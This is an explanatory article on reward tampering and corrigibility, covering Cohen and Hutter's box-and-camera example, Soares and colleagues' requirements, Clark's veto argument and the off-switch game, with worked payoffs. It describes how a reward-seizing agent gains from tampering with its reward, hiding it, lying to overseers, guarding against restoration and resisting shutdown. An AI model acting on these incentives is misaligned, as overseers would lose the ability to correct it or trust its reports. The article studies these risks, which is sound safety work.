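# Restoring a tampered reward as a correction that an AI agent resists

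## Reward signals, tampering and correction

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and designers decide what earns it. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and is in a new state. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, the AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a population of patients to cure the most. In his problem, the action is the choice of treatment and the reward is a cured patient. Programs that learn this way have since beaten people at chess and Go.

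This subject depends on distinguishing two meanings of "reward". The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives from a sensor, a program or a person. The intended reward is what the designers meant that number to measure, such as a task done well. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the signal might be a reading from a dust sensor, while the intended reward is a clean floor. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they call the signal the "observed reward".

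An agent of this kind tries to maximize its total reward over time, which may mean giving up some reward now for more later. If the task has no natural end, the plain total can be infinite, so theorists multiply each later step's reward by a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 usually written γ. Rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are then worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away still counts for about half its value, and rewards at least 100 steps away contribute about 37 of the 100. When γ is 0.9, those distant rewards add less than 0.001 to the total. An agent with a discount factor near 1 therefore has a large stake in what happens to its reward signal long after the present step.

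Textbooks place the reward computation outside the agent and assume that the agent cannot change it at will, since it defines the task. This assumption is harmless in theory, but in a built system the reward computation is part of the world, typically a program on a nearby computer with some sensors attached, so the agent's actions may be able to affect it.

### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter use a small example to show what can go wrong. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box. The agent's reward is the number the camera reads, and the agent chooses actions to maximize that number.

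The number on the box is the intended reward, and the number the camera reads is the reward signal. When nothing blocks the camera's view of the box, the two are equal, and the agent can raise its signal only by improving the world. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. The signal jumps to 1, but the intended reward stays at 0.6 because the world has not improved.

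Putting up the paper is reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward signal. Restoration is any human action that undoes reward tampering, so that the signal again matches the intended reward. Here, restoration means taking the paper away, which brings the signal back down to 0.6. If the agent had altered a line of code instead, restoration would mean putting the old line back.

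The box is magic only in that it is assumed to measure the goodness of the world correctly. No designer has such a box, but the assumption is useful because it sets aside whether anyone could express human values as a number. Any failure in the example must then come from the link between that number and the agent.

A reward-seizing agent plans to maximize the reward signal itself and has gained control of it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to pursue the camera's number, "decoupling the reward from its intended referent", even though its designers wanted it to care about the box. Their argument concerns agents that plan for reward, and a program that reward has merely shaped during training need not do so when it runs.

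### Tampering with a reward and exploiting a flawed one

An agent can also collect unintended reward without tampering with the reward process. Researchers usually call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as taking actions that are "undesired yet score highly" under the model's evaluation function. Many writers use both terms for any unintended reward, including reward from tampering, so the terms alone do not show which problem an author means.

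Suppose the designers could not get a magic box and settled for one that counts smiling faces. An agent that paid people to stand in front of the box and grin would raise the number on it, and the camera would read that number accurately. The designers would need a better box, because the agent has put nothing in the way that they could remove. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes the general point that a flawed reward calls for revising what the agent is rewarded for. Restoring a reward, by contrast, makes sense only if the earlier arrangement was worth going back to.

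A reward function is a program that takes in information about the state of the world and outputs a number. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. Reward function tampering means changing this program or interfering with the human feedback that trains or updates it. Input tampering means leaving the program unchanged but feeding it false information.

Their example of function tampering is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the reward is

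(diamond parameter × number of diamonds in the area) + (rock parameter × number of rocks in the area)

where each parameter is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, which means +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. Two features of the grid allow changes. If the agent walks past a user, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. And there are tiles that flip a parameter whenever the agent stands on them. The best plan for a standard reward-maximizing agent is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. With one of each in the goal area it receives 2 per step, where the intended function would give 1 − 1 = 0.

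The designers of this grid count it as tampering both when the agent steps on the parameter tiles and when it walks around the user to avoid the update, even though the agent changes nothing in the second case. Everitt and colleagues accordingly treat preventing updates to the reward function as a form of reward tampering, which connects their subject to the study of correction. Under this definition, an agent that rewrites its reward function and then keeps people from restoring it commits two acts of tampering.

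Their example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The program that gives the reward on arrival works correctly, but it receives a false position. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if taping pictures of them to its camera lens.

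Placing a sheet of paper in front of Cohen and Hutter's camera is another example of tampering. It is slightly hard to define as such because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues address this by considering only the features of the world that matter for the task. Here, the sheet changes the relation between the number on the box and the number in the image. Designers expect some variation in that relation, since an agent that turns its head sees something else, but the agent is tampering when it pushes the relation outside the range they intended. Whether an act is tampering therefore depends on which arrangement the designers had in mind, so no physical description of the act can settle the question. The same must hold for restoration.

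Which part of the process the agent has changed probably matters to the people doing the repair. A reward function is a piece of software, so they can run it on as many test cases as they like. The relation between the world and a camera image is harder to check, because they need to know what the world is really like. However, if the agent replaces the reward function, any penalty for tampering written into the original stops working. If the agent instead falsifies the camera image that feeds its reward, and it sees through the same camera, it may lose information it needs. That loss looks small in the box example, where the paper hides only one display.

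Function tampering has a loose precedent in animals. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. This is the origin of "wireheading", an older name for an agent taking over its own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes language models that rewrote their own reward functions, though in under one per cent of cases and in an artificial setup.

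These categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming in which false inputs make the reward function give the wrong reward. A small test environment in *MONA* (2025) is a mixed case. An agent earns 1 point for each crate it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step, over at most 50 steps. The designers want only one crate in the hole, so their ideal reward, which the agent never sees, gives +1 for the first crate and −1 for each one after it. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a crate going in. The agent can block the camera with a crate and then push all the crates into the hole. With two crates, it earns 2 points minus at most 0.5 in step penalties, while the ideal reward for the two crates is 0.

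The points correctly count the crates in the hole, so the agent has not tampered with the reward signal. It exploits a flaw in the rule for awarding points. But to do so it has to disable the device that would have stopped it, so the case also involves resistance to correction.

### Correction and the corrigible agent

Correction means any human intervention that aims to change an agent's goals, reward or operation. Examples include rewriting the agent's goals, switching it off and restoring a tampered reward. An agent that cooperates with correction, or at least does not resist it, is called "corrigible". The word is old, but its technical sense comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) compare an incorrigible system to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty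 enough to block every attempt to fire them.

Soares and colleagues set at least four requirements:

1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

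In the example of the box and the camera, the first requirement means that the agent lets people remove the paper or removes it for them. The second forbids the agent from telling them that the box really reads 1. If a draught blew a stray sheet across the lens, the third would require the agent to remove it or report it, even if the sheet might be raising its reward signal. The fourth would forbid the agent from building a second machine to protect the paper. The requirements are demanding because, according to Soares and colleagues, they conflict with the incentives that most goals give an agent. An agent that maximizes one thing will usually rate a future in which it maximizes something else as worse.

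The first requirement includes the word "alter", but much of the later literature narrows corrigibility to shutdown. Soares and colleagues began this narrowing. The formal part of their paper studies an agent with a shutdown button as a small model of the general problem, and they call shutdown "a brute form of correction". Nayebi (2026) restates their definition as five conditions, beginning with shutdown on request. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four broad requirements and then focuses on issues close to the first. The leading formulation in that area, which Thorstad credits to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently.

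An agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions and still guard the paper. It would stop as soon as anyone pressed the button, but until then it would competently keep everyone away from the camera. The 2015 definition rules this out, because a person reaching for the paper is trying to alter the system. Critch and Krueger also use the wider sense, and worry about a system that can prevent people from "modifying or disabling it".

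Unlike shutdown, restoration also leaves the agent running and receiving a signal, which is now the number on the box. The agent would lose the difference between the paper's number and the box's. If the paper shows 1, that is 0.4 per step when the box shows 0.6, and nothing when the box also shows 1.

How an agent weighs that loss depends on its objective. A reward-seizing agent aims for the signal, while an assistance agent aims for what a human wants. The assistance agent is unsure what that is and learns it from the human's behaviour, so a human reaching for the paper gives it evidence about its own objective. It may therefore have reason to defer, that is, to leave to the human a decision it could have taken itself. The usual model for showing this is the off-switch game, in which a robot acts at once, switches itself off, or waits and lets a human decide. That model concerns an off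 switch, however, and when an agent has reason to let people take the paper away is a separate question.

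## The case that a reward-seizing agent resists restoration

Until something comes between the box and the camera, every reward the agent has received equals both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. The agent's experience therefore fits two hypotheses equally well. The box hypothesis is that reward is the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that reward is the number the camera records. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the 2022 paper, Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is.

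The agent can test the two hypotheses with the sheet of paper. It writes down a number that differs from the one on the box, holds the sheet in front of the lens and checks its next reward. The reward matches the paper, since the machinery passes on only what the camera sees. That refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees. No experiment could have refuted the camera hypothesis instead, because every reward the agent receives has passed through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that when people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

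Cohen and colleagues make this conditional on a few assumptions, and in the interview Cohen goes through all six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs what a test would cost against what it would learn.
3. It does not start with so strong a bias towards the box hypothesis that it never takes the camera hypothesis seriously.
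4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some way of securing its reward probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The last two are mostly about whether the agent would succeed. To have an incentive to resist restoration, the agent needs only an available action that makes restoration less likely.

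Cohen does not think the assumptions hold for every agent. A program that only plays chess probably fails the third, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler account of its experience than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. For an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen has also designed an agent that fails the second assumption, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that meet it. A separate dispute is whether trained systems come to aim at the reward signal at all.

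Whether a test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent must give up one step's reward, also 0.6, to run the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can then collect 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those later gains total 39.6, so the test is worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis more than about a 1.5 per cent chance. With a discount factor of 0.5, they total only 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 given up, so the test is never worth running.

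### From tampering to guarding the tampering

Putting up the paper and leaving it there is a poor plan for an agent that looks far ahead, since people would notice, take it down and perhaps switch the agent off. Cohen says in the interview that tampering alone cannot bring an agent close to the maximum reward, because people might override it. Tampering could be the best plan if the agent also stops them from overriding it. The full text of the article with Hutter, which The Decoder republished, lists "meddling humans" alongside asteroids and cosmic rays among the things that might damage the camera.

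*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues explicitly that the best policy for an agent that maximizes its reward into the distant future includes making sure that humans neither turn off its computer nor end the tampering. The paper compares this agent to a grizzly bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but an adult bear can take the fish from the trainer and then has no reason to perform. Restoring the reward would be like getting the fish back from the adult bear.

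In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that if people give an advanced system the objective of maximizing its reward and then withhold reward from it, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop when it gets the chance. Restoration withholds reward in this sense whenever the box shows a lower number than the paper.

The strength of the incentive depends on the numbers, and the ones below are only illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step from the seized signal, would receive 0.6 per step from the restored signal, and would receive nothing after being shut down. If people attempt a correction and the agent does not oppose them, they succeed half the time, and a successful correction takes effect immediately.

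| | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal stays seized | 100 | 2 |
| People restore the signal | 60 | 1.2 |
| People shut the agent down | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from preventing an even chance of restoration | 20 | 0.4 |
| Gain from preventing an even chance of shutdown | 50 | 1 |

In the column for 0.99, an agent that doesn't interfere when people try to restore the signal is equally likely to get 100 or 60, an average of 80. If it can rule out restoration, it gets 100, a gain of 20. The same calculation for shutdown gives an average of 50 and a gain of 50.

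Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. Their agent can take an action that costs it something but makes its programmers less likely to press the button. The theorem gives a threshold, and the agent prefers to take the action whenever its payoff after a press would fall below it:

threshold = (payoff without a press, after paying the cost) − (cost × chance of no press if the agent stands aside) ÷ (reduction in the chance of a press)

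The theorem also applies when restoration replaces the button. Suppose the action loses the agent 10 in reward and prevents restoration completely. The threshold is then 90 − (10 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 80. The restored signal is worth 60, so the agent resists. It would stop resisting if the restored signal were worth more than 80 in total, or 0.8 per step.

### The four requirements for corrigibility

An agent that blocks someone reaching for the paper fails the requirement to tolerate alteration. Helping is worse for the agent than tolerating, because it gets 60 for certain if it takes the paper down itself. It would expect 80 from standing aside and would get 100 by blocking people successfully.

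The agent has a reason to violate the requirement not to deceive or manipulate, because people can restore a signal only if they know that something is wrong with it. Suppose the agent tells them that the box really reads 1, and this cuts the chance of restoration from one half to one tenth. The lie is then worth 16 to the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that delays tampering, and hides its intention, until people can no longer stop it. Soares and colleagues discuss the same pattern in agents generally, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

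An agent could resist restoration openly, without deceiving anyone. But in this example, a lie is worth telling if it loses the agent less than 16. Soares and colleagues doubt that a penalty for lying, added to the agent's objective, would solve this. The agent would still gain from its programmers' false beliefs, so it would have reason to look for ways of producing them that the penalty's definition of deception misses.

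The requirement to repair or report broken safety measures applies here too. Soares and colleagues give a shutdown button as their example, but an accurate reward signal serves a similar purpose because people use it to steer the agent, and the piece of paper has broken that signal. Repairing it gives the agent a total reward of 60. Reporting the piece of paper makes restoration more likely, which lowers the agent's expected total towards 60. If a camera or log that would show people what has happened fails by accident, a corrigible agent would report the failure, but a reward-seizing agent does better if nobody finds out.

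The remaining requirement is to preserve people's ability to correct the system. Blocking one attempt at restoration does not protect the agent from the next. Suppose people who meet no resistance have only a 1 per cent chance of restoring the signal at each step for as long as it stays seized. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's expected total is about 80.1, almost the same as if it faced a single even chance of restoration now. The agent would gain about 20 by removing this small but permanent chance, which it must preserve to meet the requirement.

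### In what sense this is a limiting case

A reward-seizing agent that acts on these incentives can break all four requirements. Most other goals also give an agent reason to break them, so this does not show that a reward-seizing agent is as resistant to correction as an agent can be.

The size of the loss does not establish it either. The agent loses 40 from restoration and 100 from shutdown, so it has more reason to prevent shutdown. An agent that has no interest in its reward signal but needs to keep running to finish a task may also lose everything at shutdown. It could easily gain more by protecting its off switch than the reward-seizing agent gains by protecting its paper.

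The case is stronger if the limit is on what a correction could offer the agent. The camera's number cannot go above 1, so once the agent holds it there, anything people do, including a correction, can only lower the signal or leave it unchanged. An agent that honestly pursues a slightly wrong goal and scores 0.7 out of 1 could still gain from human intervention. Most corrections would probably lower its score, but some might raise it, perhaps because a programmer knows a better method.

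People also cannot persuade the reward-seizing agent to accept restoration by explaining what they meant. They can tell it that the box mattered all along and the camera was only a way of reading it. The agent can believe them, but it judges restoration by the camera's number, and the explanation does not make restoration any better by that standard. Soares and colleagues make the same point about maximizers in general, which do not rate a change to their goal any better after learning that their programmers intended a different one. By contrast, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that is unsure what a human wants and gains from letting a rational human switch it off, because the human's decision gives it information.

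One of Cohen's interviewers suggests getting the message across earlier, during training. People could hold sheets of paper in front of the camera themselves and somehow signal that these rewards do not count. Cohen imagines the signal as a button and replies that the camera hypothesis would need only a small amendment to fit the new data as well as the box hypothesis does. Under the amended hypothesis, reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen allows that enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis so unwieldy that the agent never entertains it, and would like someone to look into this. If the method works, it does so by keeping the agent from settling on the camera hypothesis. An agent that had already settled on the amended version would have a new reason to keep people away from the button.

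This version of the limit needs qualifying, because a message can still change what the agent does by changing the consequences the agent expects. If people credibly announce that they will shut the agent down for guarding the paper, guarding becomes less attractive to it, although restoration looks no better than before.

Strictly, the claim that no correction can improve the agent's position also requires that its signal be certain to stay at the maximum. A signal at 1 today might fail tomorrow, and Cohen notes that the agent would still prefer a one-in-ten-million risk of losing its maximum reward to a one-in-a-million risk. So if the camera were wearing out, the agent could gain from letting people stop the agent for an hour to replace the part. This is a correction in the broad sense because it changes the agent's operation. But this gives the agent little reason to accept restoration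 in the example, which lowers the signal from 1 to 0.6.

### When the incentive shrinks or disappears

Preventing restoration is worth 0.4 to the agent with a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 20 at 0.99. This comparison is slightly misleading because the lower discount factor also shrinks the value of everything else the agent could get. In both columns of the table, ruling out restoration raises the agent's expected total by a quarter, from 80 to 100 at 0.99 and from 1.6 to 2 at 0.5. Both agents would therefore resist if resisting lost them no reward.

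A short horizon can keep an agent from resisting because it shrinks the gain from resistance but not the reward the agent gives up to resist. If guarding the paper uses up one step's reward of 1, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up 1 to gain 20. The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up 1 to gain 0.4, so it lets people take the paper down. If guarding meant giving up only 0.1, it would resist too.

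Delay matters even more. Suppose people cannot reach the camera for another ten steps. For the agent with the factor of 0.99, preventing restoration is still worth 18.1, or 22 per cent of what it would otherwise expect. For the other agent it is worth 0.0004, about 0.02 per cent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which models an agent deciding whether to confront humans who might shut it down, treats any improvement below 5 per cent as effectively no incentive. It finds a strong incentive to confront them if the agent is patient enough or the risk of shutdown is significant. Cohen likewise says that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave as the 2022 paper describes. One reason is that testing the two hypotheses takes up more of the time such an agent cares about, so it may never settle on the camera.

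The agent may also seize its signal without raising it to the ceiling. Suppose its paper reads 0.5 and it cannot write a higher number. The seized signal is then worth 50 and the restored one 60, so the agent gains from restoration and has reason to help. If the paper reads 0.8, the agent still resists, since ruling out an even chance of restoration is worth 10. But people could now offer it a better correction, one that raises the signal above 0.8. An agent can therefore have an incentive to resist well below the ceiling, but only at the ceiling is it true that no correction could be better. An agent that can write any number on the paper will soon replace 0.8 with a higher one.

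The agent loses no reward from restoration if the box also shows 1 and will keep showing it. If the box shows 0.95, preventing an even chance of restoration gains the agent 2.5 in expected reward, so it would not resist if doing so lost it even a modest amount of reward.

However, this exception holds only if the two signals match over the agent's whole horizon. If the box shows 1 now but the agent expects it to fall to 0.6 after fifty steps, ruling out restoration is still worth about 12. The exception is also least likely to apply when people most want to restore the signal, because that will be when the world is going badly and the box shows its lowest numbers.

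Even an exact match between the payoffs with and without a correction only makes the agent indifferent. It has no reason to block or help people, so it might leave a fallen sheet over the lens. If the payoff is higher after a correction, the agent has a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent may then accept a loss to get its own shutdown button pressed. Similarly, an agent here could put up the paper to get the higher payoff when people take it down.

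### Clark's veto argument

An agent can have reason to resist correction without ever having touched its reward. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this is true of any capable agent that treats its goal as settled. The "veto" of the title is people's standing power to modify, cap, suspend or end the agent or its goal, at any time and for any reason. Most goals take time, and the agent has to keep running and keep the same goal until it is done. As long as people might intervene, the agent expects to achieve

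X − vL

where X is what it would achieve if nobody ever used the veto, v is the chance that somebody does, and L is the average loss when that happens. In the example of the paper, X is 100, v is 0.5 and L is 40, which gives the familiar 80. Whenever L is positive, a smaller v leaves the agent with more.

Clark assumes that people's ability to intervene, the resources they provide to the agent and the typical severity of an intervention all stay the same while v changes. Clark also assumes that the agent could achieve its goal without human welfare, but later extends the argument to goals that do depend on welfare. Clark admits that under these conditions the claim is "nearly analytic", meaning that it is almost true by definition.

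Much of the argument therefore depends on the word "settled". For Clark, an agent is settled when it sees no corrective value in human intervention, meaning that it doesn't expect people to tell it anything useful about its goal or to catch mistakes it would otherwise make. An agent can be certain of its goal and still not be settled. If it knows that it sometimes makes mistakes and that its overseers notice some of them, it may achieve its goal better by keeping the overseers in place.

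Clark also discusses an objection from Gallow, who argues from decision theory that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards certain choices. Gallow would not give better than even odds that such an agent acts to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the veto argument does not depend on how desires are distributed, because an agent whose goal requires it to keep running achieves less of that goal if it is stopped early. This shows the direction of the incentive, but Clark concedes that its size remains open.

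The veto argument also does not show that the agent will resist. Clark compares accepting the veto with alternatives such as becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing their power directly. Each alternative has drawbacks, and a failed attempt may provoke a harsher intervention than the one the agent was trying to avoid.

With the earlier numbers, suppose the agent can try to guard the paper, and people shut it down if it fails. The attempt itself doesn't reduce its reward. The agent gets 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, compared with an average of 80 if it stands aside. Guarding is therefore better only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent. Below that, the agent does best by letting people take the paper down, even though it loses by restoration and has a real incentive to prevent it. The threat of shutdown works because this agent has more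 to lose from shutdown than from restoration.

Clark's argument is broader than that of Cohen and colleagues, who need their assumptions about hypotheses and tests to explain why an agent would come to value the camera's number. Clark starts with an agent that already has a goal, whatever its origin, and the goal can even be a good one. An agent that aims at human welfare would defeat its own purpose by getting rid of humanity, but it might still gain from manipulating the few people who hold the veto. For the sake of argument, Clark puts the staff of every frontier laboratory and their regulators at roughly 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. If the agent simply adds up everyone's welfare, harm to those 20,000 people can reduce the total by at most about 2.5 millionths.

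The general argument, however, is weaker than it seems when applied to restoration itself. Suppose an agent cares about the number on the box and not about what the camera sees. A sheet of paper over the lens does not change that number, so the agent loses nothing when people remove the paper, and it probably gains a working camera.

Such an agent also loses something if it is shut down, but less than the reward-seizing agent does. The box keeps showing a number after the agent stops, so the agent loses only what it was adding. If the box would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 without it, the loss is 10, and preventing an even chance of shutdown is worth 5 rather than 50. Clark makes a similar point about goals that track a population's welfare, since people keep whatever welfare they would have had without the agent. In the interview, Cohen says that an agent convinced of the box hypothesis would by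 assumption do good things, though it might seek power to make sure everything went well. An agent that resists shutdown might therefore have almost any settled goal. If it resists having the paper removed, that is more specific evidence that it cares about the signal.

The reward-seizing agent is only partly settled in Clark's sense. Nothing people tell it about their wishes changes its aim, so it learns nothing about its goal from their interventions. But it may expect people to fix a failing camera or power supply, which would keep the signal running. It therefore has reason to welcome those repairs but to obstruct anyone who tries to remove the paper.

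## Why an agent unsure of its objective lets humans switch it off

A reward-seizing agent's goal is the number the camera reads, so a person who reaches for the paper can't teach it anything about that goal. An assistance agent is unsure what people want, so the same person may know something it needs. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell built a small model of such an agent and proved that it has reason to leave its off switch working, provided the human chooses well.

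Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives such a machine the sole objective of realizing human preferences as fully as possible, so it has no purpose of its own. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. The robot also has no reason to stay switched on except to be useful to the owner.

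### The three moves

In the game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human knows U in the limited sense that she can tell whether she would rather have the action happen. She cannot write her preferences down as a program, which is why the robot does not simply have a copy. The robot moves first and has three options:

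1. It acts at once and bypasses the human, for example by disabling the off switch. The payoff is U.
2. It switches itself off. The payoff is 0.
3. It tells the human what it plans to do and waits. If she lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff, since the robot's goal is whatever is good for her. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the best thing it could do alone:

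Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The last term is the larger of the average value of acting at once and 0, the value of switching off. In this model, a rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

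| | Action is good (0.8) | Action is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Left to itself, the robot would act, because 4 is better than 0. Waiting is worth 8, so the incentive to defer is 4.

### Why waiting is never worse

The main result, Theorem 1, is that the robot's incentive to defer to a rational human is never negative. The incentive is strictly positive if the robot gives some chance to the action being good and some chance to its being bad.

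The proof compares waiting with acting at once and with switching off. Waiting and acting at once lead to different outcomes only when the action is bad, because then the human stops it, so waiting gains the average harm avoided, 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. Waiting and switching off differ only when the action is good, so waiting gains 0.8 × 10 = 8. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive if the action could be either good or bad. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller gain, because it would otherwise have picked the better alternative.

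The theorem holds even if the robot has only slight doubts. If it were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so it would still have a small incentive, of 0.2, to wait.

This is a case of a general result in decision theory. Free and accurate information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because anyone who finds it useless can ignore it. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative, and in the example that information is worth 4. If asking took human time worth more than 4, the robot should go ahead without asking. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) accepts that the more a question burdens the human, the more uncertain the robot has to be before it asks.

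Uncertainty about rewards usually makes no difference to what an agent should do. A robot that can learn nothing more about U may as well replace the distribution with its average and act as if the action were certain to be worth 4. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this may be why AI researchers almost completely neglected the subject. The average is no longer enough once the robot can observe something that depends on the true reward, such as a human's decision whether to press the off switch. It is enough again if the robot treats the press as a random event, like a lightning strike.

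The robot's incentive to let its user decide depends on how uncertain the robot is. In an example from *Human Compatible*, a robot assistant could book an expensive hotel whose net value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the user decides, there is a 60 per cent chance that she accepts, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, so the incentive is 8. If the range were −10 to +30, the average would still be 10, but the incentive would fall to 1.25. With a range of 0 to 20, the robot knows that the booking cannot do harm, so the incentive is zero.

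Much of the argument's appeal is that the robot's own objective gives it the reason to keep the off switch working. The obvious alternative is a rule against disabling the switch, but an intelligent enough robot with a strong enough incentive will find a loophole, as people do in tax law. Russell imagines a robot ordered to fetch coffee without disabling its off switch, which obeys by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. A robot that expects to do better by deferring to humans has no incentive to look for such a loophole.

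The robot also has no reason to get itself switched off. In the example, switching off leaves it 8 worse off than waiting. Soares and colleagues' agent, by contrast, would accept a loss to have its button pressed whenever the payoff after a press was higher.

### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is sure of U. If it knows that the action is worth 10 and the human makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 7.5, so the robot does better to act. If it knows that the action is worth −20, waiting for the same human is worth −5, so it does better to switch itself off. Waiting matches the best alternative only if the human always chooses correctly, and even then the robot's incentive to wait is zero.

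To be certain about U, a robot must know more than what the human wants. It might have a perfect description of her preferences and still lack some fact that she knows, such as that the hotel has flooded. *The Off-Switch Game* notes this in passing. Almost any agent that lacks facts has a reason to consult people who are better informed, even a reward-seizing agent with a failing camera. The assistance agent differs because the payoff it is uncertain about is the human's.

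Whether the robot should defer also depends on what the human knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that the robot loses nothing by always deferring to a rational human who knows everything it knows, but that it sometimes does better by not deferring when it has information she lacks.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human in the worked example errs a quarter of the time, whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good action with probability 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.25. Waiting is then worth

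0.8 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 20 = 6 − 1 = 5

and the incentive to defer falls from 4 to 1. At an error rate of one third, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, and the incentive is zero. Above that rate the robot does better to bypass her.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes before it loses its incentive to let people switch it off. The robot that was 99 per cent sure had an incentive of only 0.2, and a human error rate of about 2 per cent is enough to remove it. So although the theorem holds at any level of confidence short of certainty, how much it matters in practice depends on both the robot's doubt and the human's good judgement.

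*The Off-Switch Game* gives an example in which the robot should not defer: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has a clear idea of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. Russell also thinks that such a car should keep its passenger away from the switch. But the robot has to work out for itself whether it is dealing with a toddler.

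Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The 2017 version of the model represents this with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human in the worked example wrongly stops a good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows a bad one only 12 per cent of the time, because the bad one has twice as much at stake. The incentive to defer is about 1.4.

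For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is slightly better. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's overrides were random. The robot does better by deferring when its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness together outweigh that loss.

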